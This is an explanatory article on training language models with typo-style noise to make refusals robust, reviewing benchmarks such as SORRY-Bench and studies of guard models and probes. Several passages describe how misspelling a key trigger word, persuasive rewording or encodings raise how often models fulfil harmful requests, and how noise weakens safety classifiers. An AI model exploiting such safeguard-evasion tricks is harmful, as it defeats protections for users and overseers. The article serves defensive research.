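# Noise augmentation for safety training: lessons from speech recognition and OCR

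## What is noise augmentation, and which gap in safety training is it meant to close?

Noise augmentation means training a machine-learning system on deliberately damaged input. Developers corrupt copies of their training examples but keep the correct answers unchanged. A recording with café chatter mixed in keeps its original transcript, and a page image with added smudges keeps its original text. Engineers have done this for decades in speech recognition and in optical character recognition (OCR, the conversion of images of text into text). Researchers now apply the same idea to the safety of language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn to decline harmful requests mostly from correctly spelled examples, so they may answer a request full of typos that they would decline if it were spelled correctly. Adding typos to the training examples seems like the obvious way to close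 this gap.

### Refusal training and its tidy examples

A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing. It learns to refuse requests in a later stage. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) name two methods for this stage in *SORRY-Bench*, a test of 440 unsafe instructions. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on examples that pair harmless requests with helpful responses and harmful requests with short refusals. In preference optimization, they collect judgements about which of two responses is better and adjust the model towards the preferred kind. Refusal training is the part of this work that teaches a model to decline, and is itself part of the wider effort to make models harmless.

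The training sets also contain harmless requests, because a model trained only on refusals learns to refuse too much. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes a set with two harmless requests for every harmful one and refusals drawn from 20 stock sentences such as "I can't assist with that." *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses equal numbers of each type of request. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses each harmful prompt to create a harmful paraphrase, which the model should refuse, and a harmless request on nearly the same topic, which it should answer.

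Safety training data is likely to be cleanly spelled because much of it comes from other language models, which often spell better than users do when writing in the role of a user. WildJailbreak, a widely used public set, consists of 262,000 synthetic prompt-response pairs, according to *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025). In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran a grammar checker over real and simulated chats. Real users had an error rate of 9.17, compared with 2 to 3 for users simulated by GPT-4o-mini and about 2 for those simulated by Gemma 3. This is only a tendency, since users simulated by the newer GPT-5.2 scored 9.91 or 6.52, depending on the prompt. The evidence is also indirect, because the simulators were imitating ordinary chat users, not writing safety data.

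*Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) counted sentence forms in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and found that commands made up over 80% of the classified English prompts at every later training stage. Data this uniform in grammar are unlikely to contain many typos.

### Orthographic noise

Orthographic noise means changes to a text's spelling, letters, spacing, case or punctuation that still let a human reader work out its meaning. Each kind of change is called a noise family. The examples below show one sentence under six of these families.

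| Noise family | Result |
| --- | --- |
| None (clean input) | The doctor will call in the morning. |
| Deletion | The docor will call in the morning. |
| Insertion | The docqtor will call in the morning. |
| Substitution | The dockor will call in the morning. |
| Swap | The doctro will call in the morning. |
| Adjacent-key typo | The doctpr will call in the morning. |
| OCR confusion | The d0ctor will call 1n the m0rning. |

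The names are less standard than the table suggests, so two studies that report results on "keyboard typos" may have tested different things. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) treats a keyboard typo as an extra character from a nearby key ("mi9sspell"), while *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the intended letter with one from a neighbouring key.

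A misspelling changes a language model's input more than it changes the text on a page, because the model doesn't receive letters. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into pieces, or tokens, from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each with a number. Common words usually have their own token, and rarer strings are split into several. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is one token, but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", while Llama 3.2's splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro". Some of these pieces are themselves rare. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "asssembly", which produces "sembly", a token that a model may have had very little training on. A one-letter error can therefore replace a common token with a sequence that hardly ever occurred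 in training.

To see how much the tokenizer matters, Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters each, identical except for their tokenizers. They gave them easy completions such as "The capital of France is", in clean and altered versions, and measured the relative loss of accuracy:

(accuracy on clean text − accuracy on altered text) / accuracy on clean text

English typos, OCR errors and similar noise reduced accuracy by an average of 15% relative to accuracy on clean text. A model that answered 95% of the clean questions correctly would answer about 81% of the noisy ones correctly.

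Broken tokens do not explain all of this. Changing "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week made six of the fourteen models fail, although both words are single tokens. Another model works on raw bytes, so it has no word tokens to break, but it still lost 0.14. Larger models also cope well with words broken into fragments. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) split school mathematics problems into single characters without changing the spelling. Accuracy fell from 95.6% to 93.0% for Qwen3-32B, from 82.8% to 69.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 58.9% to 24.0% for Qwen3-0.6B.

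*Broken Tokens?* (2025) attributes this tolerance to instruction tuning, because instruction-tuned models could write coherently after unusually tokenized text and models fresh from pretraining could not. This gives some reason to think that the content of later training also affects how models handle misspellings. But a model could understand a misspelled harmful request well enough to answer it and still fail to refuse. Xie and colleagues reworded their unsafe instructions in 20 ways, including misspelling, and the rewordings as a group noticeably changed refusal rates.

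### Augmentation, coverage and kinds of noise

Some developers already train on noise, mostly in guard models, which are separate classifiers that label requests or answers as safe or unsafe. *AprielGuard* (2025) includes typos, random character changes and "leetspeak" (digits in place of letters) in its training data to make the classifier less sensitive to superficial variation. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) trains a Russian and English guard on a dataset that includes 38,729 obfuscated examples, roughly 8% of the total. The seen noise in these examples comes from eight transformations, including random capitals, invisible characters and text typed in the wrong keyboard layout. The guard was also tested on unseen noise from three transformations kept out of training: all lower case, all capitals and informal rewriting.

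The augmentation distribution is the range of corruptions the program can produce, defined by which families of noise it applies, how much of each, and where in the text. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) alters 10% of the words in each example. A restaurant review becomes "The fodo was terrible and the service was even wrse", and its label stays "negative". The paper also studies label noise, which leaves the review intact but changes its label to "positive". Label noise is an error in the training data and is unrelated to noise augmentation, despite the shared word.

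Coverage is the share of real input that is either represented in the training data or similar enough for the model to treat it the same way. The second part of this definition matters more, because nobody can list every misspelling. Counting only lower-case letters, 337 different strings are within one deletion, insertion, substitution or adjacent swap of "doctor", and tens of thousands are within two. Sperduti and Moreo call comprehensive coverage nearly impossible. They add that augmentation usually over-represents certain errors, and that spelling habits change over time while a training set does not. Augmentation can therefore succeed broadly only if training on some errors changes how the model handles others, which depends on how training on noise affects a model in general.

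Noise can also be classified by its source. Programs produce synthetic noise, while people, scanners and microphones produce natural noise. Sperduti and Moreo describe a hybrid, in which researchers insert real misspellings, for example from Wikipedia's edit history, into clean sentences. Natural noise is the kind that matters in use, but little of it is available for research. The survey identifies only one public collection made for research, with about 75,000 entries from Reddit, so researchers use synthetic noise instead. *PL-Guard* (2025), for example, tests Polish guard models on 900 items that a program corrupted with keyboard typos, OCR errors, altered accents and similar errors meant to resemble human ones.

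### How researchers count failures

Speech recognition researchers measure errors with the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript divided by the number of words actually spoken. If someone says "the doctor will call in the morning" and the transcript reads "the doctor will fall in morning", one word is wrong and one is missing, so the rate is 2/7, or 29%. OCR researchers often do the same calculation with characters instead of words. Machine translation researchers use BLEU, where higher scores are better. It measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference and penalizes translations that are too short.

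The basic measure of refusal is the fulfilment rate, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. Xie and colleagues count a response as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology. They count everything else as refusal, including a response that says "Sure" but offers nothing useful. A model that misreads a misspelled request and writes about something else therefore also counts as refusing. Other papers report an attack success rate. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reports an unsafe rate, the share of responses that a judge finds unsafe. Figures from different papers may not be directly comparable. For example, Klerings and colleagues count an attack as successful if any one of ten attempts works, which gives higher numbers than a single attempt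 would.

Over-refusal is the opposite mistake, declining a harmless request. The rate of either mistake means little without the other. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports results on both harmful prompts and harmless ones written to look suspicious. One comparison model refused 99.6% of the harmful prompts, the best score among the models listed, but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones.

Guard models and probes (small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations) score each request and flag it if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. To compare detectors fairly, researchers fix the false-positive rate (the share of harmless requests flagged) at, for instance, 1% and report the true-positive rate (the share of harmful requests caught). A threshold that flags 1% of clean harmless requests may flag far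 more than 1% of misspelled ones, so it matters which harmless requests researchers use to set the threshold.

### Closing a gap and shifting it

Adding orthographic noise to refusal training closes the gap if it also reduces failures on noise families left out of training and on the errors people really make, without causing new failures on clean or harmless requests. If it reduces failures only on the noise seen in training, or replaces them with other kinds of errors, the gap shifts. The numbers below are invented. The first four columns give the percentage of harmful requests that a model fulfils, and the last gives the percentage of harmless requests that it refuses.

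| | Clean | Seen noise | Unseen noise | Natural noise | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before noisy training | 4 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 5 |
| After: gap closed | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| After: gap shifted | 4 | 5 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

Both "after" rows have the same figures for clean input and seen noise, so a developer who tests only with the program that made the training noise would report the same success in either case. In the bottom row, though, results for kinds of typo not used in training are almost the same as before, and the model refuses more than twice as many harmless requests. These refusals, shown in the last column, could matter more in practice than the other results. If a service received a thousand harmless requests for every harmful one, the rise from 5% to 12% would mean 70 more wrongful refusals for each harmful request.

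Improving the result in one column can also worsen the result in another. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), models of 8 billion parameters trained only on harmful prompts refused 74–84% of harmless prompts phrased like jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of refusing). Mixing in an equal number of such harmless prompts cut this to 30–51%, but raised the rate of successful attacks from 2–3% to 5–8%. If fulfilment falls across all the noisy columns, the model might therefore only have become more reluctant in general.

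### What speech and OCR can teach

Engineers in speech recognition and OCR have many times invented noise, trained systems on it, and then run those systems on real recordings and pages. Their results can show when training on artificial noise carries over to real noise. Safety training has no comparable record.

The analogy is weak in at least two places, however. Speech recognition and OCR systems transcribe, and the word error rate counts both missing and invented words, so a recogniser that outputs nothing in a noisy room scores badly. A model deciding whether to refuse can make two kinds of error, fulfilling a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. The fulfilment rate counts only the first, so a model can bring it to zero by refusing everything.

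The comparison with speech recognition is also weak because some users choose their noise on purpose, whereas traffic noise does not target the frequencies that a recogniser handles worst. Sperduti and Moreo describe people who misspell words to get abuse past content moderation, or advertising past spam filters. Someone whose first spelling fails can try another, so an average over noise families may be a poor guide to what a determined user can get. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time on each of nine unseen families and 60% of the time on a tenth. The average failure rate is 10.5%, but a user who keeps trying can find the family where it is 60%.

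Training on deliberate misspellings can also teach a model to treat odd spelling as a sign of harm, if the misspellings occur mainly in the harmful examples. The model would then refuse harmless requests from people who type badly. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers corrupted both safe and harmful examples, and the augmented requests include about 0.81 harmful ones for every safe one.

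## How much do misspellings change what models refuse?

Misspelling a harmful request makes most models slightly more likely to carry it out. The average increase is a few percentage points, far less than from rewording the same request as a persuasive argument. The effect is larger in some small models. The averages understate how often individual decisions change, because models also refuse some misspelled requests that they answer when spelled correctly.

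### Misspelling as one of twenty rewordings

SORRY-Bench pairs each misspelled request with a correctly spelled version, so a difference in fulfilment comes from the wording and not the topic. Xie and colleagues wrote 440 unsafe requests as plain commands, ten on each of 44 topics from fraud to unqualified legal advice. They reworded each request in 20 ways, using six writing styles (questions, slang, uncommon dialects, technical terms, role play and misspellings), five persuasion techniques, four encodings and five translations. A small language model, fine-tuned on human judgements, classified each answer by whether it fulfilled the request.

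The original results, for models that are now old, were as follows. The changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Fulfilment of original requests (%) | Change with misspellings | Change with technical terms | Largest change with persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 30 | +5 | +19 | +65 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 0 | +15 | +64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22 | +8 | +10 | +38 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | +1 | +10 | +45 |
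| Gemma 7B | 18 | +12 | +17 | +67 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35 | −2 | +13 | +42 |
| Mistral 7B | 67 | +2 | +16 | +22 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68 | +1 | +8 | +23 |

Misspellings raised the share of harmful requests that models fulfilled by 3.4 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for technical terms. Each model answered each of the 440 requests once, so a difference of up to about 6 points could be chance. Only Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B rose by more than that. Gemma 7B went from 18% to 30%, which means it fulfilled two-thirds more harmful requests.

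In November 2026 Latif and colleagues published an audit that applied all 20 rewordings to 17 systems: nine models, plus four sizes of Qwen3, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. They report an average for the six writing styles and a figure for the worst of the 20 styles, but no separate figure for misspellings. The table gives fulfilment rates in per cent for seven of the systems.

| Model | Original requests | Mean of six writing styles | Worst of 20 styles |
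| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0 | 19.3 | 26.1 (slang) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2 | 19.9 | 57.6 (logical appeal) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2 | 23.6 | 58.5 (logical appeal) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.1 | 24.1 | 91.5 (misrepresentation) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.2 | 34.2 | 94.3 (misrepresentation) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.6 | 39.0 | 94.4 (misrepresentation) |
| VibeThinker 1.5B | 83.0 | 87.7 | 98.0 (misrepresentation) |

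Slang raised GPT-5.5's fulfilment rate more than any other style did, by 9.0 points, so misspellings cannot have raised it by more than that. The other five writing styles average about 17.9% fulfilment, less than a point above the original requests. Misspellings could still have had a large effect, but only if the other four styles averaged below the original rate. The same reasoning gives no useful limit for the other models, because the style that raised fulfilment most was always a form of persuasion.

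Differences this small are hard to distinguish from measurement noise. When Latif and colleagues ran one Olmo 3 model twice with identical settings, it fulfilled 14.2% of the original requests in one run and 14.7% in the other. That 0.5-point gap is larger than the difference between the original requests and the writing styles for Claude Opus 4.8. Responses to the original requests and to the rewordings may also have been generated or judged slightly differently. The choice of judge matters even more. GPT-5.5's rate on the original requests is 17.0% with SORRY-Bench's own judge but 3.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5, which applies a different definition of an unsafe answer.

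### Changes in both directions

Large changes in opposite directions can cancel out, leaving a small average change. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, looked for such changes by comparing pairs of answers. They gave three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B) 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, each in a clean version and two noisy ones. The light version had about three character edits, such as adjacent-key typos, a stray capital or a missing full stop, mostly near the end of the message. The heavy version had an adjacent-key typo in every second word.

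Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the answer to each noisy request matched the answer to its clean version. It declined to judge one request about biosecurity, which left 294 pairs of answers to harmful requests. The decision to refuse or comply changed in 27 of these pairs, or 9.2%. 15 went from refusing to complying, and 12 went from complying to refusing. A split at least this uneven would occur in about 70% of sets of 27 coin tosses, so the experiment shows that typos made decisions less stable, but not that they made the models more compliant overall.

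In one case, Llama refused outright when asked in clean text how to begin breaking into a guarded government building. When every second word contained a typo, it still said it could not help, but then described the building's security measures in general terms. Some of the changes towards compliance may be partial in this way.

Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026, *Can Typos Cause Harm?*) also found changes in both directions when they added typos to harmful queries or paraphrased them. Several open models answered the original queries unsafely but safely refused the altered ones. They conclude that safety training is fragile and depends on context.

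Across both noise levels in David and colleagues' experiment, 15 refusals became answers when the request was misspelled and 12 answers became refusals, a net change towards compliance of 3 pairs out of 294, or 1 point. But a user who sends both spellings and keeps whichever answer is useful gains all 15 new answers and loses nothing from the 12 new refusals, so the increase for that user is 5 points.

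### Refusing a request or failing to read it

A low fulfilment rate does not always mean that the model recognised the harm, because a misread request also counts as a refusal. Most of the models that Xie and colleagues tested answered encoded requests with nonsense, which counted as refusal, so their fulfilment rates fell by 14 to 68 points. GPT-4o apparently decoded two of the four schemes, and its fulfilment rate on those rose by 12 and 16 points.

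Scoring can exaggerate how much altered text changes refusals. In Latif and colleagues' audit, Claude Opus 4.8 fulfilled 23.2% of the original requests but only 0.8% of those in cipher. The scoring program decoded every answer before judging it, which turned answers in ordinary English into gibberish. These counted as failures to fulfil the request, so the low figure is not good evidence that the model refused.

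Translating requests can make a model fulfill more of them or fewer, depending on how well it understands the language. Mistral 7B, which struggled with Malayalam, had a fulfillment rate 58 points lower in that language than in English. Gemma 7B handled Malayalam better, and its rate was 55 points higher than in English. Inputs are risky when a model can understand them but they differ enough from its refusal training to get past it.

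Models can usually understand misspelled English. David and colleagues also used a judge to assess whether each model had interpreted the noisy request as asking for the same thing as the clean one. For harmful requests with light noise, the models had done so in 96% to 98% of cases. With a typo in every second word, the rate was 98% for Llama, 92% for Qwen3 and 86% for Gemma. Misreading therefore explains some of the changes in refusals under heavy noise, mainly for Gemma, but few under light noise.

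Results on ordinary tasks are similar. For *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote MulTypo, a program that imitates typing slips on the keyboard layouts of 12 languages. For example, it swaps two neighbouring letters in a word only if a typist would use different hands for them. People judged 10 out of 15 of its English sentences natural, compared with about 5 out of 15 from a program that ignored the keyboard. The researchers used MulTypo to test 18 open models on reading comprehension, general knowledge, mathematics, translation and language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

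With about one typo for every ten words, the instruction-tuned models' average scores fell by between 3.7% and 9.9% compared with clean text, depending on model family and size. In English, which was among the least affected languages, Qwen models lost 5.6% and OLMo models 3.0%, while Gemma models gained 2.0%. At this noise level, mathematics scores fell most and language inference scores hardly changed. With seven typos for every ten words, the Qwen models' mathematics score fell from around 40 to around 27.

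Recognising a harmful request resembles language inference, since both are classification, while producing a useful harmful answer is closer to the tasks that typos impaired more. If typos affected only comprehension, models should therefore fulfil slightly fewer harmful requests. In the original SORRY-Bench results, six of the eight models instead fulfilled more, though most of the increases were small enough to be due to chance. This is weak evidence that typos affect refusal more than comprehension.

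### Refusal's dependence on single words

Refusal might be the more fragile of the two partly because it can depend heavily on a single word, while the meaning of a request is usually spread over several. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested this in eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters by adding an unrelated word associated with harm to the end of requests that the models had previously answered. Refusal rose by 10 to 49 points. One of the models, Qwen3.5 4B, refused much more often when the word was there, even though it could usually pick out the word that did not belong in a separate conversation.

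In the reverse experiment, the researchers used the models' internal activations to find the word in each request that pushed most strongly towards refusal, and replaced it with a synonym that had no association with harm. This lowered refusal rates on harmful requests by 8 to 23 points, although the requests still asked for the same thing. They also ran a control on harmless requests that the models wrongly refused. Replacing the key word in these requests lowered refusal rates by 3 to 28 points, while replacing a neutral word changed them by at most 2.

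A typo in the key word might work like the synonym, since it removes the word's familiar form but leaves the meaning recoverable. This is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues tested whole words, not misspellings. But in Qwen3.5 4B, the only model whose internals they examined closely, a word's effect on refusal arises late in processing, after the model has recognised the word. A model that has worked out the intended word by then may react to it as usual, which could explain why misspellings affect refusals so much less than changes of wording in most models.

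Still, dependence on single words would explain several of the results above. Most typos occur in words that hardly affect refusal, so they change nothing. A few alter the key word and make refusal less likely. Others may turn a harmless word into one that looks suspicious, which would explain some of the new refusals.

### Guard models and probes

Many services use guard models as well as refusal, so typos matter for these classifiers too. *PL-Guard* made between 1 and 20 random edits to each of its Polish test items and scored the classifiers with macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its items that the classifier finds with the share of the classifier's labels for that class that are correct. A perfect classifier has a macro F1 of 1, and one that labels everything unsafe scores 0.438 on this test.

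| Classifier | Clean text | Noisy text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HerBERT, trained on PL-Guard data | 0.927 | 0.913 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.840 | 0.753 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.826 | 0.792 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.812 | 0.559 |
| WildGuard | 0.766 | 0.675 |

The best classifier on noisy text was HerBERT, a small Polish model, which lost almost no macro F1. GPT-4.1 fell most of the way to the score it would get by labelling everything unsafe. This is probably not because it can't read Polish typos, since the smaller GPT-4.1 mini lost only 0.069 with the same instructions. Macro F1 does not distinguish missed harms from false alarms, so these drops do not show how much more harmful text would get through. Also, most of the test items are answers written by language models, which would rarely contain so many typos in practice.

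When the developers added clean training examples translated from two other datasets, HerBERT's score on clean text rose from 0.927 to 0.935, but its score on noisy text fell from 0.913 to 0.879. A developer who tested only on clean text would have chosen the version that performs worse on text with typos.

Probes can be more sensitive to noise than the model they monitor. David and colleagues trained a probe to detect malicious prompts from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the user's message. At a false-positive rate of 1%, light noise reduced the share of malicious prompts it caught from 97.4% to 85.4%. Retraining on noisy prompts recovered part of that loss. The edits were concentrated near the end of the message, close to the token the probe reads.

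### Light noise and heavy noise

SORRY-Bench has only one misspelling style, so it cannot show how the gap grows with the amount of noise. David and colleagues tested two noise levels, which allow a rough comparison. Under heavy noise, they report that decisions changed at rates of 20% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 8% for Qwen3, or about 22 of 147 decisions in total. The whole experiment had only 15 changes towards compliance, so these rates appear to include changes towards refusal as well. If so, about 5 of 147 decisions (3%) changed under light noise, compared with 15% under heavy noise.

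The totals also show that between 10 and 15 of the 22 changes under heavy noise were towards compliance. The minimum is 10 because only 12 changes in the whole experiment were towards refusal. Under heavy noise, the models therefore answered 7% to 10% of all harmful requests after refusing the clean versions, and refused 5% to 8% after answering the clean versions. The net effect on compliance was between a fall of 1 percentage point and a rise of 5.

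Light noise probably raises fulfilment by 0 to 5 percentage points for most models, and by around 10 for the most affected small ones. For heavy noise, the 7% to 10% figures are a better guide than the net change to what a persistent user could gain. Those figures come from three small open models and 49 requests, so they may not hold for large commercial systems.

The position of a typo may matter more than the number of typos. Suppose refusal depends on one key word, and misspelling it lowers the refusal rate by 8 to 23 points, the drop Zhang and colleagues found for a synonym. Random typos in a tenth of the words would hit the key word about 10% of the time and lower the refusal rate by 1 or 2 points on average. Typos in half the words would lower it by 4 to 12 points. Deliberately misspelling the key word would lower it by the full 8 to 23 points with a single typo, so a test that places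 typos at random could greatly understate the effect of deliberate misspellings.

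## What does training on noise do to a model?

Training on noise makes a model more accurate, on average, on the kinds of corruption used in training. Whether it also helps with other kinds depends on how the model learned to handle the noise, and quite different solutions can do equally well during training. In image recognition, the improvement has extended mainly to corruptions that resemble the ones used in training.

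### The augmented objective

Ordinary training adjusts a model f to reduce its average loss, a number L that measures how far the output f(x) is from the correct answer y:

clean loss = average of L(f(x), y) over all examples

In refusal training, x is a request and y is the response the model should give. The loss is high when the model gives that response a low probability. Noise augmentation replaces x with a corrupted copy x′, which a program draws at random from the augmentation distribution:

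augmented loss = average of L(f(x′), y) over all examples and all the copies x′ the program could draw

Developers usually keep some clean examples in the training data. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) added noise to half of the images in each training batch, which gave clean and noisy images equal weight in the loss.

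This objective averages only over corruptions that the program can produce, so two models with the same augmented loss can behave in opposite ways on any other corruption. It also rewards average rather than worst-case performance. If 1% of the corrupted copies have a typo in the one word that triggers refusal, a model can fail on all of those copies and still be right 99% of the time. And because the loss depends only on the output, it does not determine how the model handles noise internally.

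### Small noise as a penalty on steepness

For small random noise on numerical inputs, the effect of augmentation has an exact description. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that it amounts to training on clean data with an extra penalty for steep functions. The simplest case is a model with one input, f(x) = wx, a target t and the squared error (wx − t)². Add noise ε to the input, with mean zero and variance s². The error becomes:

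(w(x + ε) − t)² = (wx − t)² + 2wε(wx − t) + w²ε²

Averaged over the noise, the middle term vanishes, because ε is zero on average, and ε² becomes s²:

average error = (wx − t)² + s²w²

The first part is the ordinary error on clean input. The second part, s²w², is a penalty on steep slopes that grows with the amount of noise. Suppose the true relation is t = 2x, the average of x² is 1 and s² is 0.25. Training on clean input gives w = 2. Training on noisy input minimizes (w − 2)² + 0.25w², which gives w = 1.6. A disturbance of 0.5 in the input now changes the output by 0.8 instead of 1, but every prediction on clean input is 20% too small in magnitude.

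For a curved function, Bishop approximated f(x + ε) by f(x) + εf′(x) + ½ε²f″(x), where f′ is the slope and f″ the curvature. Averaging the squared error then gives, to a good approximation:

(f(x) − t)² + s²f′(x)² + s²(f(x) − t)f″(x)

The last term is awkward because it can be negative, but Bishop's main result was that it drops out near the best fit. There, f(x) is almost equal to the average target at x, so f(x) − t averages to almost zero. This leaves the ordinary error plus s²f′(x)².

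Deciding whether to refuse is closer to classification, where the output is a probability p and developers use cross-entropy as the loss. Bishop's penalty for that case is the squared slope of p divided by p(1 − p). With the usual S-shaped output function, this equals p(1 − p) times the squared slope of the score that the function converts into p. Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, noise flattens the score most where the model is undecided.

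The same mathematics shows how training with noise on one input can make a model more sensitive to noise on another. Take a model with two inputs, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where both inputs always equal the target. Giving each input a weight of ½ makes the model correct on clean data. If the program adds noise to x₁ only, the penalty is s²w₁², and training can remove it by setting w₁ to 0 and w₂ to 1. Noise on x₁ then has no effect, but noise of the same size on x₂, which used to add s²/4 to the average error, now adds s². Adding noise to both inputs during training would have kept the weights equal.

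### Why spelling errors are different

Bishop's argument applies only when the noise is small enough for the slope to predict its effect. Spelling doesn't change in such small steps, since there is nothing halfway between "doctor" and "doctro". A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the numbers for "doct" and "ro" may be far from those for "doctor". A model can therefore have a gentle slope around the correct spelling and still respond very differently to the misspelled one.

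In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured how abrupt the change is. At the same noise rate, replacing random characters disturbed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as deleting random words. This is partly because replacing 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words, while deleting 10% of words affects only 10% of them. A damaged word also breaks into several unrelated tokens, whereas deleting a word leaves its neighbours intact.

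They then tested nine sentence-embedding models, which turn sentences into lists of numbers that can be compared for similarity of meaning. Performance fell roughly as e^(−kε), where ε is the noise rate and k is the speed of decline. With deleted words, k was between 1.41 and 1.57 for all nine models. With replaced characters, it ranged from 5.68 to 8.70. At a noise rate of 10%, the models would keep about 86% of their clean performance with deleted words, but only 42% to 57% with replaced characters. The wider range comes largely from differences between tokenizers, so a result about training on typos may not hold for a model with a different tokenizer.

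Two misspellings that look equally bad to a reader can be tokenized very differently. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokenizer built from web text where "teh" is a common typo is likely to give "teh" its own token, while a rarer typo would be split into several. A model therefore has to learn to connect many unrelated token sequences with the same word, as Rabe (2026) notes in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*.

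There is a closer mathematical counterpart for text, though it concerns whole words. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Data Noising as Smoothing in Neural Network Language Models*, considered a program that replaces the previous word, with probability γ, by a random word drawn according to how common it is. The probability of the next word in the noisy data is then:

(1 − γ) × p(next word given previous word) + γ × p(next word)

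If "Dumpty" follows "Humpty" 95% of the time and γ is 0.1, noise lowers that figure to about 85.5%, because "Dumpty" is otherwise very rare. The model learns to rely less on any single word of context. This kind of noise raised the BLEU score of an English–German translation model from 24.6 to 25.5, and a more careful choice of replacement words raised it to 26.0. *Induced Model Matching* (2024) disputes the theory, arguing that noise has this smoothing effect only in select cases.

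If the effect carried over to refusal training, it could reduce the dependence on single words that Zhang and colleagues found, since the model would have to refuse even when the most telling word was missing. Light misspelling would probably help less, because the word usually remains readable and the model can keep relying on it.

Training cannot avoid these difficulties by covering every misspelling. A whole request has far more possible misspellings than a single word such as "doctor". In a request with 60 letters, each letter can change into 25 others, which gives 60 × 25 = 1,500 versions with one substitution. Two substitutions can fall on 1,770 pairs of positions, and each pair can be filled in 25 × 25 = 625 ways, which gives 1,106,250 versions. Twenty noisy copies of the request would cover at most 1.3% of the single substitutions and less than 0.002% of the double ones.

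Common words are easier to cover because each one occurs in thousands of training requests. For rare words and combinations of errors, the model has to generalize from the misspellings it has seen.

### Ignoring, compensating or memorizing

A model can do well on noisy training data by ignoring the noise, which would be the best outcome for refusal training. After the first few layers, "doctro" would lead to much the same activations as "doctor", and whatever the model had learned about the clean word would automatically apply to the misspelled one.

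It is hard to tell from a model's scores whether training on noise has changed its internal representations. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* compares models trained on clean examples with models trained on examples containing typos, and most task scores hardly differ. Llama 2 7B classified the sentiment of reviews with 94.1% accuracy after clean training and 94.0% to 94.4% after training with typos. Wrong labels did far more damage. At a noise ratio of 40%, they cut the accuracy of Qwen2 0.5B from 94.4% to 57.7%. The paper notes that two models with equal scores may have the same internal representations or quite different ones.

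A model can also recognize the noise and compensate for it. *Whisper-AT* (Gong, Khurana and colleagues, 2023) found signs of this in Whisper, a speech recognizer trained on 680,000 hours of varied internet recordings. Whisper makes fewer errors than comparable systems in background noise, and many researchers would have expected it to filter that noise out. To check, Gong and colleagues played it recordings of 50 kinds of environmental sound and trained a small classifier to name the sound from Whisper's activations.

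A classifier that identified sounds from Whisper's activations was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 82.2% for one that used the activations of another recognizer, HuBERT, and 78.5% for one that used a version of wav2vec 2.0 designed to be robust. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. Information about the sound faded in the deeper layers of the other recognizers but remained in Whisper's. Whisper tended to transcribe speech well only over sounds that the classifier could identify, though it did poorly over some identifiable sounds because they overlap too much with speech.

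The most robust recognizer therefore carried more information about background noise. Gong and colleagues conclude that Whisper identifies the noise and takes it into account when transcribing the speech. They add that a robust system does not have to work this way, and that learning to ignore noise may be more practical with less data. The noise Whisper learned from was already in its recordings, so the finding does not show what a model learns when a program adds the noise.

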